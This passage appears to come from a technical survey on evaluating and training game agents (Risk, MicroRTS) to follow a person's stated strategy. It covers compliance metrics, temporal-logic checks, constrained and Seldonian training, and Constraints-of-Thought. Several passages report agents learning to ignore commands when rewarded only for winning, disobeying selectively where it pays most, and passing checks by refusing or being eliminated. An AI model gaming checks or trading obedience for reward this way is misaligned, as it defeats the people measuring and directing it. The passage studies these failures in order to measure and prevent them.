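A system that suggests strategies also has to decide how many to show. In their main study, Dodeja and colleagues gave 60 people the three-question test and then showed each person one of four selections:

- the single strategy that matched best
- three similar strategies
- three strategies that included an opposing one
- all eight strategies

Participants could read each strategy's goals and constraints, see its troop placements, and watch an agent play it for two turns. They then rated the system.

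They found a single recommendation significantly more usable than three similar ones. It also scored higher than the mixed selection and the full list, but those differences were not significant. The number and type of recommendations made no significant difference to how intelligent the system seemed or how much work the task felt like. People who thought the suggestions fitted their own strategy tended to rate the system as more usable and more intelligent.

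Participants rated the recommendations without committing to one and playing it. The study therefore shows what people find convenient, which may not be what most accurately records what they want. The participants' average age was 23.5, so the results may not apply to older players.

Showing people only one strategy may also inflate their ratings. In the first pilot for the questionnaire, 12 people saw only the strategy that matched their answers and rated its alignment 5.44 out of 7. The researchers suspected that people were simply agreeing with what they saw, so they added the opposite strategy for comparison.

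Reading a translation back to the player and asking whether it is right could run into the same problem. It would be better to have the player explain the strategy first, and then show them the translation next to a version with one or two constraints changed. If the player cannot tell which version matches their strategy, they have not really confirmed the translation.

### Writing the specification first

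A tester can also write the goals and constraints first and then produce the text from them, so the tester knows exactly what the right answer is.

Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *OrbitTAMP* for spacecraft manoeuvres, which raise the same translation problem as games. They wrote a specification for each mission and turned it into an English command with fixed templates. They used no language models in either step, so that no model would be tested on text that a model had written.

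An operator might give the order of the manoeuvres and a limit on the total time without specifying how long most of the steps should take. The specification leaves those durations blank, and a correct translation must do the same. The planning software can fill them in later, but it may not overwrite anything the operator specified. The Risk form doesn't allow blanks for goals, so players had to give all six a number whether or not they had an opinion.

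The researchers produced three sets of 100 commands. They used the first to develop their prompts, wrote the second in the same style with new missions, and wrote the third in the terse style of radio messages. They counted a translation as correct only if it matched the whole specification.

| Translator | First set | New missions | New missions, radio style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 98% |
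| Qwen3.5-9B | 75% | 78% | 70% |
| Ministral3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Hand-written rules | 92% | 92% | 57% |

A strong 2026 model can thus translate clear commands almost perfectly, at least when given a description of the permitted manoeuvres. The hand-written rules did well until the phrasing changed, so a tester who generates text from templates should keep some phrasing styles entirely out of development.

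The radio-style commands also show that a workable plan can fail to meet the specification. Using the hand-written rules to translate these commands, the system produced a workable trajectory for 85% of them, but the trajectory met the original specification for only 60%.

Risk researchers have also generated text this way, but only for training. Tambwekar and colleagues generated 4,000 sets of goals and constraints and used a simple grammar to turn them into descriptions. Pretraining on these descriptions raised their model's accuracy on constraints from 65.8% to 68.2%. In one description they print, the imaginary player cannot handle troops on more than two continents but, a few sentences later, needs them on at least five. A program should check each specification for such contradictions before anyone turns it into text.

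The larger weakness is that nobody wanted any of these things. Template text has none of the hesitation, second thoughts and half-explained reasons that make real descriptions hard to translate, so a score of 98% on it is little evidence of accuracy on a paragraph like the one about Purple. A compromise would be to give people the specification and ask them to explain it in their own words. The correct specification would still be known and the language would be human, though the writers would be explaining someone else's plan.

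Takubo and colleagues also ran their planner directly on the original specifications, which showed how well it could perform with perfect translations. The same comparison would be useful in Risk. If an agent breaks a constraint when given the player's text but follows it when given the correct specification, the translation probably caused the failure. If it breaks the constraint in both cases, a better translator will not help.

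## Turning stated intent into scores

Once the tester has a record of what the person wants, a program can compare it with the agent's play. Each constraint becomes a predicate, a small program that reads a game state or a move and returns yes or no. Each goal becomes a number, because a person can want more or less of something like fighting.

### From a sentence to a predicate

"I must not have troops on Red" needs very little interpretation. If n(t) is the number of troops the agent has on territory t, the constraint holds when

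n(Red A) + n(Red B) + n(Red C) = 0

To score "I need to protect the borders of Purple," the tester has to decide which territories form the border and how many troops are enough to protect each one. Opponents can enter Purple at Purple A and Purple E, but the only way out is from Purple A. A program that defined a border territory as one with a way out of Purple would exclude Purple E, where the player in the Purple example put seven of the 14 troops.

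Alrashedy and colleagues define a check for each of the nine templates on the dataset's form. Each check returns 1 if a draft breaks the constraint and 0 if it does not. A draft breaks a constraint if the player:

- has no troops on a required continent
- has troops on a forbidden continent
- cannot reach a named continent in one move
- leaves the border of a named continent undefended
- has too few troops to defend a continent
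- holds fewer territories than required
- has troops on fewer continents than required
- has fewer troops per territory than required
- has troops on more continents than allowed

A programmer still has to interpret these one-line definitions. The player in the example put seven troops on Purple E, five on Purple C and two on Purple D, and the model answer includes "I must place at least 7 troops to effectively defend a country". The draft passes if one territory with seven troops is enough, but fails on Purple C and Purple D if every occupied territory needs seven.

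The phrase "per territory" suggests the stricter version, but the player's own text fits neither version well. It mentions seven troops only for Purple E, which faces Red. The closest predicate would be n(Purple E) ≥ 7, but the form has no template for specifying a single territory.

The tester should run every predicate on the player's own draft before testing any agent. If the draft fails, the predicate may be wrong or the player may have filled in the form carelessly, and either error could later be mistaken for a failure by the agent.

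### From a goal to a number

Alrashedy and colleagues also give a formula for each of the six goals. The table applies them to the player's draft. The published list includes only links between continents, so the calculations assume that all territories within a continent touch each other.

| Goal | Formula | Score of the player's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Surround enemy territories | g₁ = occupied territories next to an enemy ÷ available territories next to an enemy | 3/11 = 0.27 |
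| Occupy as many territories as possible | g₂ = territories held ÷ available territories | 3/11 = 0.27 |
| Keep troops close together | g₃ = 1 − (average distance between two held territories ÷ largest distance on the map) | 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 |
| Fight as many battles as possible | g₄ = troops next to an enemy ÷ all troops | 14/14 = 1 |
| Fortify the borders of controlled continents | g₅ = border troops on controlled continents ÷ all troops on those continents | 0/0 |
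| Fight opponents one at a time | g₆ = 1 − (opponents next to the player ÷ most opponents possible) | 0 or 0.5 |

The largest distance is seven steps, for example from Purple B to Yellow A, because troops have to follow the arrows through Green and Red.

Some of these scores would surprise the player. The draft gets the maximum score for battles, although the player "wasn't too keen on getting involved in battles", because the formula counts troops that could fight and all three territories touch black's part of Purple.

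The border score is undefined because black holds two Purple territories, so the player controls no continent. A program that treated Purple as controlled anyway would return 0.5 if it defined a border territory as one that outsiders can enter, and 0 if it defined it as one with a way out.

The last score depends on how the program treats the one-way link from Red B to Purple E. Grey can attack the player across it, but the player cannot attack back. If the program counts every opponent who can attack the player, it counts grey and black, and the score is 0. If it counts only opponents the player can attack, it counts only black, and the score is 0.5. The first count seems better for measuring danger, and the second for measuring whom the player has chosen to fight.

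Even then, the formula does not quite match the player's goal of fighting one opponent at a time. With two opponents, a draft that faces exactly one of them scores 0.5, while a draft that faces neither scores 1.

The formula for keeping troops together also has gaps. It averages over pairs of territories and ignores how many troops are on each, so placing 12, 1 and 1 troops on three territories would score the same as placing 7, 5 and 2 on the same three territories. If a player puts all 14 troops on one territory, there are no pairs to average and the formula would divide by zero. The formula for surrounding enemies rewards contact with them, which an agent can achieve without surrounding anyone.

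### Combining goals and constraints

Alrashedy and colleagues combine these measures into one score for a draft v:

V(v) = w₁g₁(v) + … + w₆g₆(v) − λ[c₁(v) + … + c₉(v)]

Each weight w is how much a goal matters, each c is one of the nine violation checks, and λ is a penalty large enough to outweigh all the goals. No goal score exceeds 1, so any λ above the sum of the weights is large enough. With six weights of 1 and λ = 10, a draft that scores perfectly on every goal but breaks one constraint gets 6 − 10 = −4, so it ranks below a draft that scores zero on every goal and breaks no constraints.

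A search program can sensibly rank candidate drafts this way, as long as the constraints are right. Suppose the program requires seven troops on every occupied territory. The player's draft then loses λ, while a draft with seven troops each on Purple C and Purple D loses nothing. The program would choose the second draft, which leaves Purple E empty for an army from Red to occupy.

The weights also cannot be negative, whereas players rated goals from −100 to 100. A player who rates battles −80 means that fighting would harm the strategy. The lowest weight, zero, only removes battles from the score, so the program would not score a peaceful draft higher than a violent one.

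The tester can fix this by dividing each rating by 100 and using the result, including its sign, as the weight. Alternatively, the program can give a weight of 0.8 to the opposite goal, 1 − g₄. Both methods rank drafts in the same order because 0.8(1 − g₄) equals −0.8g₄ plus a constant. The penalty λ must then exceed the sum of the weights' absolute values.

The formula also has only one check per template, even though a player can use the same template twice. If the player requires troops on both Purple and Blue and the agent puts none on either, the formula subtracts λ only once. A tester should write one check for each constraint the player stated.

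The combined score is also a poor measure to publish because its size depends on an arbitrary λ. A reader who sees a score of −4 also cannot tell which constraint the agent broke.

### When a condition has to hold

A predicate checks one moment, but most instructions concern a whole game. "No troops on Red" could apply to the draft, the end of each turn, every moment or the final position. Suppose the agent stays off Red for four turns, enters on turn five and remains there until the game ends on turn eight. It passes at the draft and at the end of four of the eight turns, but fails if the constraint applies to every moment or to the final position. If the person said "until turn five", the agent followed the instruction fully.

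Computer scientists write such conditions precisely in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) gives the version for records that end, as a game's record does. Its operators include "always" (the condition holds in every state from now on), "eventually" (it holds in at least one state from now on) and "until" (one condition holds until another becomes true).

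Planning researchers use a similar set. Marzal, Babli and colleagues (2017), in *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks*, explain ten operators from a standard language for describing planning problems. They include deadlines, conditions that may become true at most once, and conditions that must follow one another. The operators also differ in how soon a program can reach a verdict:

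| Instruction | When it applies | When the program can decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Start with seven troops on Purple E" | at the draft | when the draft ends |
| "Finish each turn with seven troops on Purple E" | at each turn's end | after each turn |
| "Never enter Red" | always | at once if the agent enters, otherwise at the end |
| "Take Green at some point" | eventually | at once if the agent succeeds, otherwise at the end |
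| "Take Green by turn five" | by a deadline | by turn five |
| "Hold Green when the game ends" | at the end | at the end |

A program can stop an agent from breaking only some constraints during play. It can block an attack on Red, but no single move proves that the agent will never take Green, so that goal has to be checked when the game ends. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), which checks language models that use software tools, likewise leaves "eventually" rules until the agent has finished.

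Scoring "Avoid Red until black is out" also requires choosing a definition of "until". Under the usual definition, black must be eliminated at some point. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) also lists a weaker version, which an agent can satisfy by keeping to the first condition forever. An agent that avoids Red all game but never eliminates black would fail the first version and pass the second. The weaker version seems fairer here because eliminating black is a separate instruction, and the agent should not lose marks twice for failing to do it.

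Testers should read the definitions of these operators as well as their names. In the planning language, "hold-after 5" requires only that a condition hold in a single state after time five, although the name suggests that it must hold throughout the period after that time.

An agent can also pass some checks by doing nothing. An eliminated player has no troops, so it can no longer break the rule "never enter Red". Elkoussy and Perez had this problem with a rule that every name and number in an answer must appear in something the model had looked up. A refusal contains no names or numbers, so it passes. When they gave models a stricter prompt, most of the larger models' improvement came from refusals. In Risk, the program should stop scoring an agent when it is eliminated and record the elimination separately.

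### What a whole-game check needs

The formulas from Alrashedy and colleagues score only the draft, like most published checks of intent in Risk. The formulas for surrounding enemies and occupying territories stop working once normal turns begin, because they divide by the number of available territories and nearly every territory has an owner soon after the draft. A whole-game version could use the share of all 21 territories that the agent holds. For battles, it could count the attacks the agent starts, since having troops next to an enemy is only an opportunity to fight.

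The program also needs to check the board at a fixed moment. Suppose the agent ends its turn with seven troops on Purple E, and grey kills three of them before the agent moves again. A check at the end of the agent's turn counts the seven troops it chose to leave there, while a check at the start of its next turn counts the four that survived. For most constraints about defence, the end-of-turn check is the better test of whether the agent obeyed.

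Some breaches last longer than the decision that caused them. Players normally cannot abandon a territory, so an agent that enters Red on turn five will probably still have a troop there at the end of turns six, seven and eight. Counting bad turns would then give four violations for one decision. The program should also count how many times the agent attacked into Red.

It also helps to attach each check to the phases of a turn that can affect it. After the draft, an agent can normally enter a new continent only by attacking, so the program should check the attacks to find when the agent broke the constraint about Red. A constraint on the number of troops on a border depends on placement, attacks launched from there and the final move.

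Finally, the program has to record whether the agent had a chance to meet or break each constraint. In the Purple draft, for example, the player had no way to break the constraint about Red. An agent with three new troops cannot bring an empty border up to seven. The program can find these cases by checking whether any legal sequence of moves that turn would have changed whether the constraint was met.

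Leaving out such cases can hide obedience, since an agent may have no chance to enter Red because it deliberately stayed far away. The tester should therefore publish the number of cases left out and check whether the agent or the starting position caused them.

### Compliance rate and joint compliance

With these records, the tester can calculate how often an agent meets constraints. Let a = 1 if the agent had a chance to meet or break constraint j in game i, and 0 otherwise. Let m = 1 if it had a chance and met the constraint, and 0 otherwise. Then

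compliance rate = sum of m over all games and constraints ÷ sum of a over all games and constraints

joint compliance = games in which m = a for every constraint ÷ all games

The second formula counts the games in which the agent met every constraint it had a chance to meet or break. The tester should leave out games in which the agent had no chance to meet or break any constraint.

Suppose an agent plays ten games with three constraints each, and in four of the games it never gets a chance to enter Red. That leaves 26 chances to follow or break a constraint. If the agent follows the constraint in 23 of them, its compliance rate is 88%. Its joint compliance, the share of games with no failures, is 70% if the three failures happened in different games and 90% if they all happened in one, a difference the person who gave the instructions would notice.

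*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of measures for language models that follow long instructions in software tasks. It also leaves conditional constraints out of the score when the condition never arises. Its instructions contained 11.9 constraints on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the best compliance rate, at 59.8%, and no model met every constraint in more than 27.2% of instructions.

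These formulas treat all constraints as equally important, which the player may not. Elkoussy and Perez give each constraint a weight and calculate

weighted compliance = 1 − (weight of broken constraints ÷ weight of all constraints)

If protecting Purple has a weight of 3 and the two other constraints each have a weight of 1, an agent that enters Red scores 0.8 and one that abandons Purple scores 0.4.

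The weight given to each instruction should come from the person who gave it. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) uses a language model to sort the requirements in a question into mandatory, important and optional ones by type. Places and actions are mandatory, quantities are important, and exclusions are optional. This may be reasonable for the general questions in that paper, but in Risk "stay off Red" is an exclusion, and it could easily be the instruction the player cares about most. The commander's intent dataset does not record how much each constraint mattered, so any weights for it would be guesses.

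### Many constraints at once

An agent can meet each constraint reliably and still often fail to follow the whole strategy. If it meets each of eight constraints 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all eight in 0.9⁸ = 43% of games. With six constraints, close to the dataset's average of 5.62, it meets all six in 53%.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, had 15 language models write short texts under one to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or using an exact number of paragraphs, and used programs to check the results. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time on average but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. The rate of meeting every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints for the strongest model, GPT-5.5, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

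Newer models would probably do better, and many of these writing constraints are harder than anything on the Risk form because a model has to count words or letters as it writes. We can therefore learn little about Risk from the exact numbers, though the gap between the two measures should appear there too.

Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, with a mean correlation of 0.067, but a tester still can't estimate joint compliance by multiplying averages. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the 5.7% that Vasileva observed. This is at least partly because the average combines very different models, and a few strong ones can account for most of the complete successes. Over all the tasks, GPT-5.5 met every constraint 64% of the time and Kimi K2.6 only 7%.

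Constraints in Risk are also likely to fail together. An agent told to keep its troops on one continent and stay off Red can break both constraints with a single attack. The strongest correlations in Vasileva's study were of this kind, such as the one between two constraints that both depended on the number of sentences. The tester should count directly from the games how often an agent meets all its constraints together.

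### Distance from the player's own placement

Alrashedy and colleagues evaluate drafts in a different way, by comparing them with where the player put troops. They use earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one placement into another. If f(t, u) is the number of troops moved from territory t to territory u, and d(t, u) is the number of steps between them, the distance per troop is

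smallest possible sum of f(t, u) × d(t, u) ÷ total troops

The player put seven troops on Purple E, five on Purple C and two on Purple D. Suppose an agent puts six on Purple E, six on Purple C and two on Purple D. Moving one troop one step makes the placements identical, so the distance is 1/14, or about 0.07. If a second agent puts all 14 on Purple E, it would have to move five troops to Purple C and two to Purple D, each one step away, so its distance is 7/14 = 0.5.

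The first agent is much closer to the player, but it breaks the seven-troop constraint on either reading because none of its territories has seven troops. The second agent satisfies that constraint on both readings, keeps all its troops on Purple and stays off Red. By the stated constraints, only the second agent followed the strategy, although some players might well prefer the first agent's draft.

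Players can usually carry out a strategy with more than one draft. Two people who want to protect Purple may distribute their troops differently, and the same person might do so on another day. Measuring how much drafts usually differ between people with the same constraints would help in judging an agent's draft. If the agent's draft differs from the player's by no more than that, it is about as close as the draft of another person with the same strategy would be.

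Results from Alrashedy and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of measure diverge. In their baseline, a small OpenAI model chose the constraints and goal weights from a player's text, and an optimization program then found the highest-scoring draft that met those constraints. The resulting drafts matched players' placements poorly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 57%. The language model may have misread some of the texts, so the scoring formula is not necessarily to blame. The result still shows that a draft can score well on extracted goals and constraints without resembling what the player did.

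The distance also depends on whether the tester follows the direction of the arrows. Red B leads directly to Purple E, but the way back takes five steps through Green, under the same assumption about links within continents. Ignoring the arrows' direction gives each pair of drafts a single distance.

Alrashedy and colleagues do not say how they measured the distance between territories. Readers can use their published averages, which range from 0.51 to 1.15, to compare methods but cannot convert them into troops and steps.

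### Which measures to report

Each of these measures can make an agent look better than it is:

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | how often the agent wins | whether it played as told |
| Compliance rate | how often it meets constraints it could have broken | whether it meets them all in the same game |
| Joint compliance | how often the person gets everything they asked for | how close the other games came |
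| Goal scores | how far the agent pursued each goal | whether the formula matches what the person meant |
| Earth mover's distance | how much a draft resembles one person's draft | other good drafts, and everything after the draft |
| Human ratings | whether the play looks right to people | violations that nobody notices |

Scoring only success can favor a model that follows instructions less closely. In a test outside board games, Elkoussy and Perez gave models step-by-step procedures to carry out with software tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right answer 94.4% of the time, with a weighted compliance score of 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B was right only 43.3% of the time but scored 0.874 for compliance.

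For a test in Risk, it seems best to report joint compliance first, because it is closest to what the person asked for. The report should also give the compliance rate for each constraint, with the number of chances the agent had to comply and separate figures for the draft and later turns. An average over all constraints can hide one that the agent always breaks.

The tester should also score each goal separately, in units a reader can picture, such as attacks started per turn. The tester should report the person's rating beside each score, since ten attacks per turn could be excellent or terrible depending on what the person wanted. The results should include win rate and eliminations too, because a person may reasonably reject an agent that follows every instruction but loses every game.

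Earth mover's distance is worth adding only for drafts that start from the same position as the player's. Human ratings are most useful for finding mistakes in the predicates. If an agent satisfies every predicate but the person who gave the instructions says it ignored them, the tester should review the predicates before trusting the score.

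## Building agents that are meant to follow the intent

An agent trained only to win is not rewarded for doing well on these scores. The tester can add a reward for following the person's stated strategy, but the agent may still earn more reward overall by disobeying.

### How an agent trades obedience for wins

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for winning and loses 1 point if it enters Red too early. If entering early raises its chance of winning from 40% to 60%, it averages 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points by disobeying and 0.4 × 10 = 4 by obeying, so training pushes it to enter Red early.

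A penalty above 2 points would reverse this, but the tester cannot know that threshold in advance because it depends on the opponents and on how well the agent plays, which changes during training. If the penalty is very large, the agent may learn to avoid attacking almost anywhere and rarely win.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, show how much the size of a penalty matters in a much simpler problem. They predicted job applicants' ability from made-up data and penalised predictions that favoured one group. With half the right penalty, the predictions were still clearly unfair, and with double, they were less accurate than necessary. They found the right penalty only by running extra analyses on more data than a normal user would have.

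Training to win can also teach an agent to ignore instructions. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Wang and Wu, 2022) trained agents for MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. All the agents began by imitating recorded games in which people played in pairs, with one person giving commands such as "attack" or "retreat" and the other controlling the units. One agent then trained only to win, without commands, while another trained with a method meant to keep it obedient.

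| Commands during the test | Wins, trained only to win | Wins, trained to win and obey |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| Random | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Deliberately bad | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| Very good | 89.3% | 92.6% |

Random commands are usually bad advice, so an obedient agent should lose more often when it receives them. They barely lowered the win rate of the agent trained only to win. That agent still responded to some commands, since very good ones helped it a lot. It had probably kept part of what it learned from imitation.

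Xu and colleagues also gave the obedient agent random commands while training it to win. That version won about as often with random commands as with none. Following a random command usually makes the agent more likely to lose, so an agent trained on wins and losses learns to ignore such commands.

### Winning subject to a minimum success rate

An alternative is to state how often the agent must obey and let the training program find the right weight. Xu and colleagues moved towards this by training an agent to win as often as possible while limiting how far its behaviour could depart from that of the human players. They alternated between training it to win without commands and training it to imitate both the human records and its own winning games.

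This is an indirect measure of obedience, and Risk has no comparable records of people carrying out commands over whole games. People also noticed less difference between the agents than you would expect from the win rates. Thirty students played with four of the agents and ranked them by how well they followed commands. The obedient agent had an average rank of 2.3, and the agent trained only to win had an average rank of 2.8.

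Leenders and colleagues measure obedience directly, with a program that checks whether each command succeeded. They write the training problem as

maximise J(θ), subject to ρ(c) ≥ τ(c) for every command c

θ is the agent's adjustable settings, and J(θ) is its average reward from the game. The success rate ρ(c) is the share of finished attempts at command c that succeed, and τ(c) is the lowest success rate allowed for that command.

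To train towards this, the program gives each command a multiplier λ(c), which is the weight on obeying it, and combines everything into one quantity:

J(θ) + sum over all commands of λ(c) × [ρ(c) − τ(c)]

The agent's settings change to increase this quantity, while the multipliers change in response to the success rates. With the researchers' minimum of 0.8 for every command, the rule after each round of training is

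new λ(c) = old λ(c) + 0.01 × [0.8 − measured success rate]

Each multiplier starts at 0.3. If a command succeeds only 60% of the time, its multiplier rises by 0.002 per round and reaches 0.5 after 100 rounds. If the success rate then rises to 95%, the multiplier falls by 0.0015 per round, and the agent can focus more on winning. In the Red example, the penalty would keep rising past 2 points without anyone having to calculate that number.

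The measured rate is a running average, because a single round may include only a few attempts. The program does not change a command's multiplier if fewer than five attempts at that command finished in the round. It also keeps every multiplier between 0.05 and 1.

Another rule deals with commands the agent seems unable to learn. If a multiplier stays near its maximum for 100 updates and the success rate remains too low without improving by more than two percentage points, the program cuts the multiplier to its minimum until the rate improves. This stops one command from dominating training, but the instruction the agent follows worst may then get the least weight, so testers should record when this happens.

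An agent required to obey in at least 80% of attempts can still choose to disobey in the 20% where it gains most, such as those just before a win. If the person cares about those moments, they need a separate minimum for them.

### The MicroRTS agent

MicroRTS is a two-player game in which workers gather resources and construct buildings, and barracks produce light, heavy and ranged fighting units. Leenders and colleagues gave their agent four commands at a time, one for each of four slots. There are 16 commands across the four slots, which allows 192 combinations. Each command has a success criterion and a deadline in ticks, the game's time steps.

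| Slot | Number of commands | Example | Success criterion | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 4 | Grow | at least one more worker than at the start | 300 ticks |
| Army composition | 6 | Light and heavy | each type makes up at least 25% of new fighting units, and together they make up at least 80% | 1,300 ticks |
| Military posture | 4 | Offense | the army is in an attacking position at least half the time | 600 ticks |
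| Worker policy | 2 | Harass | a worker stays in the opponent's half for 40 checks in a row | 240 ticks |

An attempt can end in success, failure or a timeout. If a new command replaces an unfinished one, the program leaves the unfinished attempt out of the success rate. Repeating a command does not restart its deadline, so the agent cannot get extra time.

The agent's neural network receives the commands along with the state of the game, so the same position can lead to different moves under different commands. During training, the program calculates separately how much each move helped the agent win and how much it helped with each command. It puts these figures on a common scale before applying the multipliers, because otherwise the reward with the largest numbers would dominate.

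Training lasted 240 million steps. For the first 40% of training, the commands followed randomly generated schedules. After that, a second program that searched for winning commands chose them in a growing share of games, up to 60%. The other games kept using the random schedules, so the agent continued to practise commands that did little to help it win.

By the end, success rates ranged from 75% to 100%. Five of the 16 commands had rates slightly below the minimum, with "heavy" the lowest. Seven commands had multipliers at the lowest permitted value because the agent met those commands easily. A high success rate does not show that the command caused the behaviour, since the agent might have done the same thing without it.

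The commands for army composition, unlike the others, also went through a separate part of the network that turned them directly into preferences for building certain units. The researchers trained that part on the correct answers, so we cannot credit the multipliers alone for the agent's success in building the army it was told to build.

Training with commands did not seem to make the agent weaker. When the second program chose its commands, the agent won 97 of 100 games against an agent with the same basic design and amount of training but no commands. Each agent came from a single training run, so another run might give a different margin.

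The minimum applies to each command separately, so all four may succeed together much less often. To guarantee that all four succeed together at least 80% of the time, however the failures overlap, the minimum for each command would have to be 95%.

Risk would need a larger set of commands. Tambwekar and colleagues count 190 possible constraints with the blanks in their templates filled in. An instruction such as "never enter Red" also produces only one final result per game, so a training program would need many games to estimate its success rate. It may be more practical to use one multiplier for each of the nine templates and give the network the name or number that fills the blank, though good results on Blue could then hide poor ones on Red. Goals would need thresholds, such as "start at most two attacks per turn", before they could have success rates.

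### Seldonian methods

The 80% minimum is a training target, and the method doesn't estimate how likely the finished agent is to meet it. Thomas and colleagues propose learning algorithms, which they call Seldonian, that must keep to a limit with a stated probability. Tambwekar and colleagues had this kind of method in mind when they collected strategies as goals and constraints.

The requirement is

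Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the agent it produces from that data. The function g is above zero if the agent exceeds the limit. If the person will accept an early entry into Red in at most 10% of games, g is the agent's true rate of early entry minus 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the probability that the algorithm produces an agent that exceeds the limit must be at most 5%.

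An acceptable agent may still enter Red early in up to 10% of its games. The 5% is the risk that the algorithm produces an agent that exceeds this limit.

Thomas and colleagues' algorithms split their data in two. They use one part to choose a candidate and the other to calculate an upper bound on how badly it might behave. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

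In Risk, the second part would be a set of fresh games. One of the formulas that the researchers use, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

upper bound = observed violation rate + √[ln(1/δ) ÷ 2m]

where m is the number of games. With δ = 0.05, an agent that never enters Red early needs 150 games to get its upper bound down to 10%. An agent that does so in 5% of games needs 600.

This formula is cautious because it works for many kinds of measurement. For a simple yes-or-no result, 29 games without a violation are enough, since an agent with a true violation rate of 10% would get through all 29 less than 5% of the time. The researchers also suggest a t-test, which usually needs less data but gives only an approximate guarantee. It would be a poor choice here because its upper bound is zero after just two games without a violation.

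For the guarantee to hold in Risk, the tester would need to meet several conditions:

- The test games must play no part in choosing the agent. A tester who tries 20 agents on the same games and keeps one that passes may simply have picked a lucky one.
- Each game must count as one result, because turns in the same game affect each other.
- The map, starting positions and opponents must come from the same mix that the agent will face later. A guarantee from games against cautious opponents does not cover aggressive ones.
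- The predicate must match what the person meant.
- Something acceptable must happen when the algorithm finds no solution, such as using a scripted agent or asking the person to change the instructions.

If the person gives several constraints, the tester can combine them into one check that fails when the agent breaks any of them. The guarantee then applies to following all the constraints together. Separate guarantees for each constraint would leave the same gap as the separate minimums in MicroRTS.

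A "No Solution Found" result can be useful. The player in the Purple example wanted to beat Black first and avoid Red, which may be impossible from that draft. If so, an ordinary training program would return an agent that breaks one of the instructions. A Seldonian algorithm should usually return "No Solution Found" instead, which would prompt the tester to look for the conflict.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated insulin treatment for diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward included a penalty for this. Their algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It guaranteed only that a new treatment would be no worse than the existing one on this measure, which is easier than meeting a fixed limit. A version for Risk could similarly guarantee that further training will not make an agent worse at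 following a person's stated strategy.

### Constraints-of-Thought

These training methods require a great many games, and an agent may not understand an instruction outside its list. A language model can accept a new strategy in ordinary English straight away. The difficulty is getting its moves to match. Alrashedy and colleagues combine a language model with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Their method, Constraints-of-Thought, works as follows:

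1. The language model reads the strategy and the map and writes a list of pairs. Each pair has an intent in ordinary words, such as reinforcing a border to deter an enemy, and a constraint that a program can check, such as placing five troops on a certain territory. The program drops pairs that are incomplete or illegal.
2. The search runs once for each pair. It starts from the current position and follows the best moves it has found so far until it reaches a position it has not explored.
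3. The language model proposes several moves from there.
4. A predicate discards the proposals that fail the current constraint, and the search adds the others to its tree.
5. The program scores the new positions and uses the results to update the scores of the moves that led to them.
6. After the last run, the program takes the best sequence of moves and removes any that violate the constraints.

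To decide which move to follow in step 2, the search picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c√[ln(1 + N) ÷ (1 + n)] + λ log P

Q is the move's average score so far. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move there, so the middle term favours moves it has rarely tried. P is the probability the language model gives the move, and c and λ set the weights of the last two terms.

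If every proposal fails the predicate in step 4, the program keeps those that pass a second check, which the paper does not define. This check is presumably looser, so a move that breaks the constraint can enter the search. Step 6 may remove the move later, but the program does not replace it, so it can return an unfinished plan. For example, if it removed a placement of five troops from a draft, only nine of the 14 would be on the board.

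The researchers measured how far each draft was from the player's own, using earth mover's distance. Lower numbers are better.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Intent-constraint pairs without search | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Search without the pairs | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Full method | 0.51 | 0.54 |

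The full method had the lowest distance with all six language models. Its lead over step-by-step reasoning was small for two of them, at 0.03 and 0.02. Neither the pairs alone nor the search alone did better than direct prompting, so the benefit came from combining them.

It is less clear that the constraints were responsible for the gain. The researchers reran the method with parts removed, using GPT-4.1 on 200 examples. Removing the constraints raised the distance only from 0.51 to 0.52, removing the intents raised it to 0.53, and removing both raised it to 0.79. The intents and constraints seem to carry much of the same information, so the language model can do nearly as well with only one. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that most of the gain comes from using constraints to restrict the moves.

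There is some evidence that the timing of the filter matters. On 100 examples with GPT-4.1, discarding moves during the search gave a distance of 0.75, compared with 0.86 when the program applied the constraints only afterwards. It was also faster, at 9.8 seconds per example instead of 13.6. Both distances are much worse than the 0.51 for the full method in the main experiment, so this comparison may not carry over to the full dataset.

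All these results are for drafts, and the paper gives no compliance rate for Risk. In a whole game, the method would also have to handle dice, opponents' moves, and constraints that no single move can satisfy.

### Separating the planner from the executor

Another option is to have one system choose what to do and another carry it out. The MicroRTS agent already works this way, but the program that chooses its commands optimizes for winning. A person, or a language model given the person's strategy, could choose the commands instead.

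*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemma 3 27B, as the planner in a game where two teams of two fight to hold a zone. About twice a second, the model assigned each player on its team one of four skills: going to the zone, fighting, defending the zone or retreating for health. Separate agents, trained by reinforcement learning, carried out the skills.

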